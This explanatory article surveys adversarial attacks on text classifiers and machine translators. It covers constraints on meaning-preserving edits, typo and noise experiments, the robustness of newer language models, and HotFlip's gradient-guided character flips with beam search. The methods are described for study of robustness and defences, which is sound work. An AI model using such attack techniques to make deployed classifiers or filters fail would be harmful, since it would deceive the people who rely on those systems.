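# Word-substitution and character-perturbation attacks on text classifiers and machine translators

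## What counts as a small change to a text

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Since the mid-2010s, most text classifiers and machine translators have been neural networks, which learn from large collections of examples. From 2017 on, researchers showed that they could make such systems fail by swapping a few words for near-synonyms or changing a few letters. An input altered to cause such a failure is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong but a person would still judge it as before.

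Whether a person would still judge a text as before depends on how much the attacker may change. In image research, where the idea of a small change took hold, a simple numerical rule sets the limit. Text research has no equivalent, so the designers of each attack have had to write their own rule.

### The limit on pixels

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". A network receives an image as a long list of numbers. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to those numbers that would make the network assign a category they had chosen. The changes they found were hardly visible, yet they made a well-known image network label a series of photographs "ostrich". The researchers counted these labels as errors because such a tiny change cannot alter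 what kind of object a picture shows.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put a number on "tiny". Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 levels of brightness and discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the full range. If no pixel moves by more than the file format can record, a classifier has no good reason to respond. The researchers therefore set a ceiling, written ε (epsilon), on how far any one pixel may move, and moved all the pixels at once:

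x' = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and J measures the model's error against the right answer. The gradient ∇J shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the error, and the sign function keeps only that direction. In their demonstration ε was 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale that their network used. The network labelled the altered picture of a panda "gibbon". That picture has been reprinted many times, including in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The definition is still in use, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also starts from a panda and a small numerical distance between two images.

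Such small steps are enough because they add up. A simple model might multiply each input number by a weight and sum the results. If an image has 150,000 numbers and the weights average 0.01 in size, shifting each number by 0.007 in its harmful direction changes the sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5, though no single number has changed noticeably.

The limit ε does not always keep a change invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε at 0.25, a quarter of the full range of pixel values, for a standard collection of handwritten digits. They argued that this was acceptable because each pixel is roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty. The limit must always keep the right answer the same, and a very small ε also makes the change invisible.

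### Why text has no such limit

Letters and words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly and has to replace it. A network first converts each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a slightly changed list will almost never match any word in the vocabulary.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that the usual measures of change to an image do not carry over to text. The largest change to any single number representing a word is hard to compute when an altered word is missing from the model's dictionary, because that word has no numbers. Counting the altered positions is easy but not very informative, because two edits with the same count can differ completely in meaning.

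Replacing "good" with "fine" in the review "The acting was good" changes one word, and the review is still positive. Replacing "good" with "bad" also changes one word, but it makes the review negative. A classifier that switches its output from positive to negative after the second edit is correct, so the edited review is not an adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) requires that an edit leave the "should-be" output, the answer the model ought to give, unchanged.

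Treating an edit that changes a text's meaning as small also undermines adversarial training, a common defence in which developers add altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on images of digits and cut one model's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. They could safely keep the original labels because the limit on pixel changes kept each digit recognisable. A developer who kept the label "positive" on a sentence changed to "The acting was bad" would be training the classifier on a false label.

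Most changes to a text are visible. A reader who has both versions can spot any swapped word, and a reader who has only the altered version may still notice a misspelling or an odd phrase. The few exceptions use characters that look alike or do not display. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts attacks on text by whether their designers aim for *visual* imperceptibility or for *semantic* imperceptibility, where the edit may be obvious but must preserve the meaning.

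### Four kinds of constraint

By 2020 there were many attacks on text, with nearly as many definitions of an acceptable edit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gave these definitions a common vocabulary. It defines an attack as successful when the altered text fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the pair of original and altered text. It sorts the constraints into four kinds and illustrates each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

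| Constraint | What it requires | A variation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks as if nobody had modified it | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

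Attackers usually adopt a semantics constraint because an edit that preserves a text's meaning should also preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues point to an exception. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

A word substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its class. If "a superb thriller with a clever ending" becomes "a superb thriller with a tidy ending", the review is still positive but makes a different claim about the ending. Studies with human readers therefore have two things to test. Label preservation means that readers still assign the altered text to its original class. Meaning preservation is stricter, and requires readers to agree that the meaning is unchanged.

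Overlap is the closest equivalent of the pixel limit because a program can compute it exactly. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Film" and "films" are one edit apart. Edit distance does not account for meaning. In the sonnet, changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes four replacements and reverses the season, while changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" takes more than twice as many edits and keeps the meaning.

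Whether a text meets the non-suspicion constraint depends on the setting. "Gonna" would look suspicious in an altered Shakespeare sonnet because Shakespeare never used the word, but a phrase that looks odd in an academic paper may pass in a kindergartner's homework. Sometimes the constraint does not apply. People who download an illegally copied PDF, for example, may know that someone has altered the file and not care. Researchers measure suspicion as the share of altered texts that readers attribute to a computer.

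Morris and colleagues do not require every attack to meet all four kinds of constraint. Attacks that misspell words do not preserve grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase a whole sentence do not limit edit distance. Some later work is stricter. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), for example, presents all four as conditions of a successful and realistic example.

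### Measuring similarity by machine

An attack may try hundreds of altered versions of one text, too many for human readers to judge. According to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), attackers therefore rely on automatic proxies at two stages. Some limit the permitted edits in advance, and others measure the distance between the original text and the finished result.

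Most proxies for meaning start from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them from large bodies of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

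Ordinary word vectors are unsuitable for choosing synonyms because opposites occur in the same contexts ("an expensive hotel", "an inexpensive hotel"), so their vectors lie close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a widely used set of vectors, and they include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić and colleagues were building dialogue systems, such as restaurant guides, that have to distinguish cheap from expensive.

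Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors by minimising the sum of three penalties:

- a penalty for every pair of known antonyms whose cosine similarity is above 0;
- a penalty for every pair of known synonyms that do not point the same way;
- a penalty for every word that drifts away from its old neighbours, so that the rest of the learned information survives.

Adjusting the vectors with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing dictionaries took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On a test that compares the vectors' similarity scores with human ratings of 999 word pairs, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and a stronger set of vectors went from 0.69 to 0.74. The average human rater reaches 0.78. Some of the new neighbours are still related words rather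 than synonyms, such as "London" and "BBC" for "British", so an attacker who accepts any close neighbour as a synonym will sometimes change the meaning of the text.

A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, so an attacker can reject any altered sentence whose cosine similarity to the original falls below a minimum the attacker chooses. A low minimum lets changes of meaning through. Attackers often use the model introduced in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018). Morris and colleagues report that its correlation with human judgements on a standard set of sentence pairs is 0.782, compared with 0.865 for a later model that its developers had tuned for the purpose.

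The standard score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short runs of words a machine translation shares with a human reference. Researchers normally compute it over a whole test set, but one sentence shows the arithmetic. If the reference is "the film was a great success" and the output is "the film was a huge success", five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, about 0.54, for a score of 54. The output "the film was a dismal success" would also score 54, because BLEU doesn't measure how wrong a mismatch is.

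### Access to the model, and two ways to count

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, as in the panda example. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and learns which words matter by changing them and checking how the model's score changes. Black-box attacks usually need many queries, but they work against a commercial service whose owner keeps the model private.

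Researchers report the outcome of an attack as an attack success rate and an after-attack accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The attacker tries to alter only those 900, since the model already gets the others wrong, and finds a permitted alteration that fools the model for 720 of them. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all 1,000 reviews that the model still labels correctly when the successful alterations replace the originals, which is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%.

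Accuracy under attack and attack success rate are not interchangeable. A weaker classifier that starts with 700 correct answers out of 1,000 and loses 520 of them also ends at 18% accuracy, though the attack success rate is only 74%. Both figures depend on which edits the attack allows. Looser rules give the attacker more versions to try, so a high success rate may reflect a fragile model or a lax definition of a harmless edit. When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules of one well-known attack, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

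### Precursors before 2017

People were altering texts to beat classifiers well before the adversarial panda image. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 unaltered messages, all 481 after words were added, and 408 after synonyms were substituted. A filter designed for the spammer's best move missed 93 and 164, respectively, under the two attacks. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to attack it.

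*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) extended the gradient method from images to a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. The white-box attack computed the direction in which a word's vector should move to hurt the prediction, then substituted the dictionary word closest to that direction. Changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 made the network misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. One negative review became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Wang and colleagues later entered the same edit into a commercial sentiment service, and its output also changed from negative to positive. A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the sentence is not normal English. Papernot and colleagues set no constraint on meaning or grammar and left both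 to future work.

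## Typing errors and machine translation

Papernot and colleagues searched for the words that would hurt a classifier most, but machine translators proved so sensitive to spelling that an attacker hardly needed to search. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) put misspellings and typing errors into French, German and Czech talks and ran them through neural systems that translate into English. They picked the errors by rule or at random, without using gradients to find the most damaging letter. Every standard system they tried lost more than half of its BLEU score.

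### Three translators that read parts of words

Early neural translators had no vector for a word outside their fixed vocabulary. By 2017 developers were moving to systems that work with letters or fragments of words, which can make use of a familiar stem or ending inside an unfamiliar word. One might expect such a system to cope with "nosie", since all the letters of "noise" are there. Belinkov and Bisk tested three designs:

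- **char2char** reads the source sentence as a string of single characters and writes the translation one character at a time.
- **Nematus**, a toolkit behind several top entries in translation competitions, works with fragments. A procedure called byte-pair encoding builds them by merging letters that often occur together, so a common word stays whole and a rare one splits into pieces.
- **charCNN** keeps the word as its unit but computes each word's vector from its letters. A thousand filters slide along the word, each covering six characters at a time, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response.

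They used existing trained versions of char2char and Nematus for German and Czech. They trained charCNN themselves on transcripts of TED talks, and it was the only one of the three they tested on French. The test sentences also came from TED talks, with roughly 800 to 1,400 per language.

### Real errors and invented ones

Nobody had yet published a collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so Belinkov and Bisk made lists of errors that people had actually made. The French list came from Wikipedia's edit histories, where users correct one another's words. The German list combined Wikipedia revisions with writing by language learners, and the Czech list came from essays by non-native speakers. To create what are called natural errors, the researchers replaced every word in the talks that had an entry in the list with one of its recorded errors, choosing at random if there were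 several.

The lists covered 65,156 French words, 6,036 Czech words and only 1,344 German words, with two or three recorded errors per word on average. Because the German list covered common words, the procedure still replaced 40% of the words in the German test set, compared with 41% in the French and 51% in the Czech.

The researchers also invented errors of four kinds, shown here on the word "noise":

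- **Swap:** two neighbouring letters change places, but never the first or last letter ("nosie").
- **Middle random:** all the letters between the first and the last change order ("nisoe").
- **Fully random:** all the letters change order ("iones").
- **Keyboard:** a neighbouring key replaces one letter ("noide").

The swap and middle-random rules leave words of fewer than four letters alone. The other two apply to every word.

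The BLEU scores below compare each system's output with a human translation of the original, correctly spelled talk.

| Language | System | Clean text | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
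| German | Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Nematus's score on German fell from 34.22 to 10.68 with natural errors, to 3.39 with swaps and to 0.61 with keyboard typos. At 0.61, the output has almost nothing in common with the reference translation. In French and Czech, middle-random scrambling lowered scores about as much as swaps did. Keyboard typos lowered Nematus's scores the most in both German and Czech, probably because one wrong letter breaks a familiar word into fragments that rarely occur together.

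Natural errors look less harmful than synthetic ones in this table, but they affected only about half of the words or fewer, while keyboard typos affected every word.

Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether an ordinary spelling checker would solve the problem. They translated the texts with natural errors using Google Translate, then corrected them with Google's spelling checker, accepting its first suggestion every time, and translated them again. The French score fell from 43.3 on clean text to 16.7 with errors, and recovered to 21.4 after correction. The German score fell from 38.7 to 18.6 and recovered to 25.0. The Czech score fell from 26.5 to 12.3, and correction lowered it slightly further, to 11.2. The checker often offered a long list of possible Czech word forms, and choosing the right one probably requires analyzing the sentence's grammar.

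### Whether people could read the altered texts

A misspelled sentence is an adversarial example only if people still understand it the same way. Belinkov and Bisk write that translation systems fail on "moderately noisy" texts that people read without trouble. Their direct evidence about human readers comes from a native German speaker who easily translated an internet joke written in jumbled German words, without knowing the joke beforehand. The joke describes a supposed Cambridge study, according to which people can read words with jumbled letters if the first and last letters stay in place.

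None of the three systems translated the German correctly. char2char repeatedly described Cambridge University as one of the most important features of Cambridge University. Nematus copied most of the German words into its output. charCNN's output mentioned crude oil, recycling and a "cool cap".

This striking contrast rests on one text and one reader, and the text has only middle-random scrambling. The researchers did not ask anyone to read the altered talks. They cite an experiment in which jumbled letters slowed reading by 11%, and note that most such research concerns English. They included fully random scrambling "for completeness" and call it extreme. People may not be able to follow a talk in which every word looks like "iones" either, so the near-zero scores on such text are weak evidence of a gap between people and machines.

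"Moderately noisy" also understates the natural errors, which changed 40 to 51% of the words. Few people make that many errors in every sentence, and the German and Czech error lists came partly or wholly from language learners.

The procedure also ignored context. One pair in the German data is "sieht" (sees) and "zieht" (pulls), which a writer may confuse because the two words begin with similar sounds. Swapping them turns "Er sieht das Auto" (he sees the car) into "Er zieht das Auto" (he pulls the car). A system that outputs "he pulls the car" has translated its input correctly but still gets a lower BLEU score. The French list contains many such pairs because wrong homophones were among the most common corrections on Wikipedia. Later scoring rules for attacks on translators account for how much the meaning of the source has changed.

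### Averaging letters, and training on errors

Belinkov and Bisk tried two remedies. The simpler one represents each word as the average of its letters' vectors, so the order of the letters has no effect. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" get the same vector, and so do "listen" and "silent".

Trained on clean text, the model that averages a word's character embeddings scored 34.26 BLEU in French and 27.53 in German, whether or not the letters were in order. Those scores are 7 to 8 points below charCNN's on clean text, but far above the 1.71 and 1.02 that charCNN scored on words with fully shuffled letters. Averaging does not help with errors that change which letters a word contains, and the French score was only 4.27 with keyboard typos and 12.58 with natural errors. In Czech the model scored only 3.73 even on clean text, possibly because Czech words take so many forms.

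For the other remedy, adversarial training, the researchers put errors into the source side of charCNN's training data. The French scores show the pattern:

| Errors in the training data | Clean text | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Fully random | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
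| All three, mixed | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of error protected the model against that kind but hardly at all against the others. The mixed model, for which the researchers picked a kind of error at random for each sentence, was robust to all of them but scored 5.6 points lower on clean text. It also raised the score on natural errors from 14.02 to 31.60 in German and from 10.20 to 18.38 in Czech. Its translation of the Cambridge text was recognisable, though it had "technology" instead of "order".

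charCNN's filters offer a clue to how it learned this. After training on fully random words, each filter gave nearly equal weight to the characters it covered, so the network had in effect taught itself to average letters. Keyboard and natural errors produced much more varied weights, and the mixed model fell in between.

No model trained only on invented errors did well on natural ones, and the best French score was 18.71. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors by hand and found that 34% followed the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". All four kinds of invented error keep the length of the word, and none imitates pronunciation.

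The model therefore did well on natural errors only when it was trained on them, and the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list had about 3,400 misspelled forms, few enough for a model to learn many of them individually. The experiment does not show how the model would handle a misspelling that was not on the list.

### Invented errors that do help

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, kept real errors out of training altogether. Their translator was a transformer, a network that processes all the words of a sentence in parallel, with filters over letters as in charCNN. During training they left 60% of the words alone and gave 10% each a deletion ("whle" for "whale"), an insertion ("wxhale"), a substitution ("whalz") or a swap ("wahle"). They drew new errors every time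 the model went through the data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had used one fixed set. For testing they used lists of real errors from the same kinds of sources as Belinkov and Bisk, and they varied the dose. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

| Share of words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained with invented errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
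| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

Training with the largest amount of artificial errors recovered 10.85 of the 21.71 points lost to real errors, or 50%. It recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text rose or fell by less than one point.

Deletions mattered most. Leaving them out of the mixture lowered the German score at the highest noise level from 23.34 to 14.96. Leaving out insertions lowered it by 4.53 points, and leaving out swaps by only 0.27. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions force the filters to tolerate letters at unusual distances from one another. This would also explain why training on scrambled letters and keyboard typos had not helped Belinkov and Bisk's models with real errors. In their German sample, a third of those errors were missing letters.

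The table also shows smaller losses when fewer words were wrong. The model trained on clean text lost 1.5 BLEU points in German with 2.4% of words wrong, 2.3 in French with 3.3%, and 0.9 in Czech with 1.6%. The severe failures described earlier come from texts in which every second or third word is misspelled.

### Errors on social media

How often people misspell words depends on where they write. For *MTNT* (Machine Translation of Noisy Text), Michel and Neubig (2018) collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and commissioned professional translations. The test set has about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and French and between English and Japanese. The organisers of a 2019 competition on robust translation adopted the collection (*Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, 2019).

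Michel and Neubig deliberately looked for untidy comments. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word missing from a large body of clean text. They then scored each line with a language model trained on that text and kept comments with a line less probable than 99% of the clean sentences. Even so, a checker found only 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words in the English test sentences. That is ten times the rate of 0.21 in a standard set of news articles, but about a twentieth of the share of words that Belinkov and Bisk altered. The French rate was 4.60, although the French checker also counted proper names as errors.

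Besides spelling errors, the difficulties in these comments include abbreviations ("tbh" for "to be honest"), mixed languages ("This is so kawaii"), dialect, emojis, and swear words masked with asterisks.

Karpukhin and colleagues tried their training method on this collection and found no overall improvement. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They call the result preliminary because they did not try many mixtures of errors. They plausibly suggest that misspellings are a small part of what makes the comments hard to translate. Many unusual spellings are deliberate and far from the standard form, like "catho" for "catholique", and training on single-letter errors does not prepare a model for such slang.

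### Translators since 2022

All of these systems learned one language pair at a time from a limited collection of translated text. Developers have since built much larger systems, including general language models that translate on request. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four generations of systems on the same sentences. OPUS models are conventional translators for a single language pair, with 74 to 235 million parameters (adjustable numbers). NLLB is a 3.3-billion-parameter translator for 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is the commercial model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT.

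They put errors into 10% to 100% of the words in a standard multilingual test set. The errors were swaps, dropped letters, doubled letters and neighbouring keys. They scored the output with COMET, a neural network trained to agree with human ratings of translations. They then fitted a line to the decline and read off how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results for English to German:

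| System | COMET on clean text | Swap | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

The four systems score within four points of each other on clean text. When every word contains a swap, the OPUS model loses most of its score, much as Belinkov and Bisk's systems did, while GPT-3.5 loses about 4 points. The systems rank in mostly the same order across the eight language directions that Peters and Martins tested, but GPT-3.5 lost about 21 points on swaps when translating from Korean.

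The tests did not establish why some translation systems handle typing errors better than others. None of the open models were specially trained to handle errors. Size alone does not explain the difference, and neither does the number of languages, because M2M, a multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size did nearly as well as the larger NLLB. Part of the reason may be how each system splits misspelled words into fragments. The OPUS English-to-French model used 1.25 fragments per English word on clean text and 2.71 on text with keyboard typos, compared with 1.24 and 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

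Peters and Martins also used real errors, from tweets that other researchers had corrected. About 7% of the English words needed correcting. They translated the original and corrected tweets and measured how much lower the estimated quality was for the originals. For English to German, the drop was 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. These results are better evidence about everyday use than tests that put an error in every word, because people made these errors in their own writing. On the Reddit comments, too, GPT-3.5 scored highest and OPUS lowest.

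Spelling correction has therefore become less useful. A neural corrector raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words contained an error, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores. On the Reddit comments, correcting the text first lowered every system's score by at least one point. The correctors were trained on other kinds of writing, and wrong corrections to the comments do more harm than the few real misspellings.

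### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most artificial typos do not look like the ones people make when typing. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and it never replaces the first letter of a word or changes a number. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. On average, English readers judged the typos natural in 10.0 of the 15 sentences from this generator, and in 4.8 of the 15 sentences where the same types of edit were made without regard to the keyboard. In every language, sentences with more typos looked less natural, which is a further reason to discount results from texts with an error in every second word.

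The researchers tested 18 open language models on text with such typos, in several tasks including translation. In a comparison over four languages, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.35 on translation with one typo for every ten words, and 29.68 with seven for every ten. With real edits from Wikipedia inserted at the same two rates, its score fell from 35.20 to 22.47. Some of those edits replace a word with a different one, so part of the extra loss probably has the same cause as in the example of "sieht" and "zieht".

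Typos harmed the Gemma models' translations out of English less than their translations into English. When the source text is English, the typos are in the language that such models have usually been trained on most. In Peters and Martins's test, Tower had shown the same difference and NLLB the opposite. Larger Gemma models were also less affected. Averaged over all tasks, one typo per ten words lowered the smallest model's score by 9.9% and the largest model's by 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend with size.

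The largest model in this comparison had 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Typos probably affect today's biggest commercial models less than either of these, but neither study tested them. Other recent evidence is thinner. *Lius* (2026) describes a translator for Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. It includes a few misspelled inputs that the system handled well, such as "emudian" for "kemudian" ("then"), but no scores.

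Phonetic spelling still causes translation errors. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the French message "Thomas stoplé qitte nabila", in which "stoplé" stands for "s'il te plaît" ("please"). The model mistook "stoplé" for a form of "stop" and began its translation with "Thomas stopped". It made the same mistake when given instructions on how to handle non-standard spelling.

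They also found that the human reference translations follow different rules. All four collections they examined correct spelling mistakes, but only one also restores lengthened words such as "gooooaaaallll" to their normal spelling. The other three use an equivalent in the target language. A system that writes "goal" can therefore score well on one collection and badly on another, even though it handles the source the same way.

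Readers may not notice when a modern machine translator fails. Peters and Martins found that as they added more errors to French sentences, the English output of NLLB and GPT-3.5 declined in quality but stayed fluent. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tested three commercial language models on the ancient Greek of the physician Galen, similarly warns that the models may translate a corrupt passage into confident-sounding nonsense where a human translator would flag the problem.

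Correctly spelled sentences can also be translated badly. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model to rewrite English sentences to be harder to translate. The rewritten sentences contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals, but they lowered the average COMET score of NLLB and an OPUS model from 0.63 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

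## Character flips chosen by gradient

Belinkov and Bisk chose their typing errors without using information from the translator, and their worst results came from texts with an error in nearly every word. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a white-box attack on classifiers that process text letter by letter. The attack uses the model's gradients to find the few letters whose change would do the most harm. In one example, a classifier labelled a news story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in the story's closing phrase, "in a mood of optimism", made the classifier label it science and technology with 95% confidence.

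### How HotFlip chooses a letter

A character-level network receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The letter's own entry is 1 and the others are 0. If the alphabet has only the letters a, c and t, then a is (1, 0, 0), c is (0, 1, 0) and t is (0, 0, 1), and "cat" is (0, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1).

Replacing a letter moves the 1 to a different entry. Changing the a in "cat" to t adds −1 to the entry for a and +1 to the entry for t, and leaves the other entries unchanged. The vector for this flip is v = (0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 1; 0, 0, 0).

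As in the panda example, the gradient of the model's error J gives the rate at which J would rise if each entry rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adding the products gives an estimate of how much the flip would raise J. Since v has a single −1 and a single +1, only two terms are left:

estimated gain = ∂J/∂(new letter) − ∂J/∂(old letter)

Both derivatives are taken at the position of the flip. With some invented derivatives, the calculation for "cat" looks like this:

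| Position | Current letter | ∂J for a | ∂J for c | ∂J for t | Best flip | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | c to a | −0.3 |
| 2 | a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | a to t | +0.8 |
| 3 | t | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | t to c | +0.2 |

With an alphabet of only "a", "c" and "t", HotFlip would change "cat" to "ctt". Computing the exact loss for each option would require running the network on six altered words. HotFlip needs one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes all nine derivatives, one for each letter at each position.

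The estimate can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a flip moves an entry from 0 to 1. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) flipped one letter in every word of a set of German sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means both measures rank the sentences identically. They concluded that the estimate was good enough for ranking possible edits.

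### Insertions, deletions and longer searches

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips, because every later letter moves one place to the right. Inserting a t after the c in "cat" gives "ctat". The second letter changes from a to t, the third from t to a, and the empty fourth place becomes t, which makes three flips. A deletion works the same way, with the letters moving left. The estimated gain is the sum over all the flips in the chain. This sum would favor long chains, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divided it by the length of the edit's vector, which is √(2N) for N flips.

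One edit is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search to find several that work well together. At each step, it computes new gradients for each altered text it has kept, adds the estimated gain from every further edit to that text's running total, and keeps a fixed number of texts with the highest totals.

With a beam of b texts and a limit of r flips, the gradient-based search needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would run the model on every possible flip, which takes on the order of brL|V| passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| characters. For a story of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a limit of 20 flips, the gradient-based search needs about 200 passes in each direction, and the exact search needs about 2.8 million passes.

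### The test on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They let the attack change up to 10% of a story's characters, used beam search with a width of 10, and ran it on a tenth of the 7,600 test stories.

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier chose a wrong category with at least a given confidence. With the threshold at 0.9, the attack still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories. With the threshold at 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character story. Reaching 0.9 presumably took more changes. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. A search that kept only one text at a time did worse, especially at high confidence.

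The attack could not turn a word into another word in the model's vocabulary. The study of translators used the same rule because German pairs such as "Nacht" (night) and "nackt" (naked) cause the same problem as "sieht" and "zieht". The rule excludes many such cases, but it misses real words that the vocabulary lacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues list an edit that changes "ships" to "hips", which is an English word even if the news stories did not contain it.

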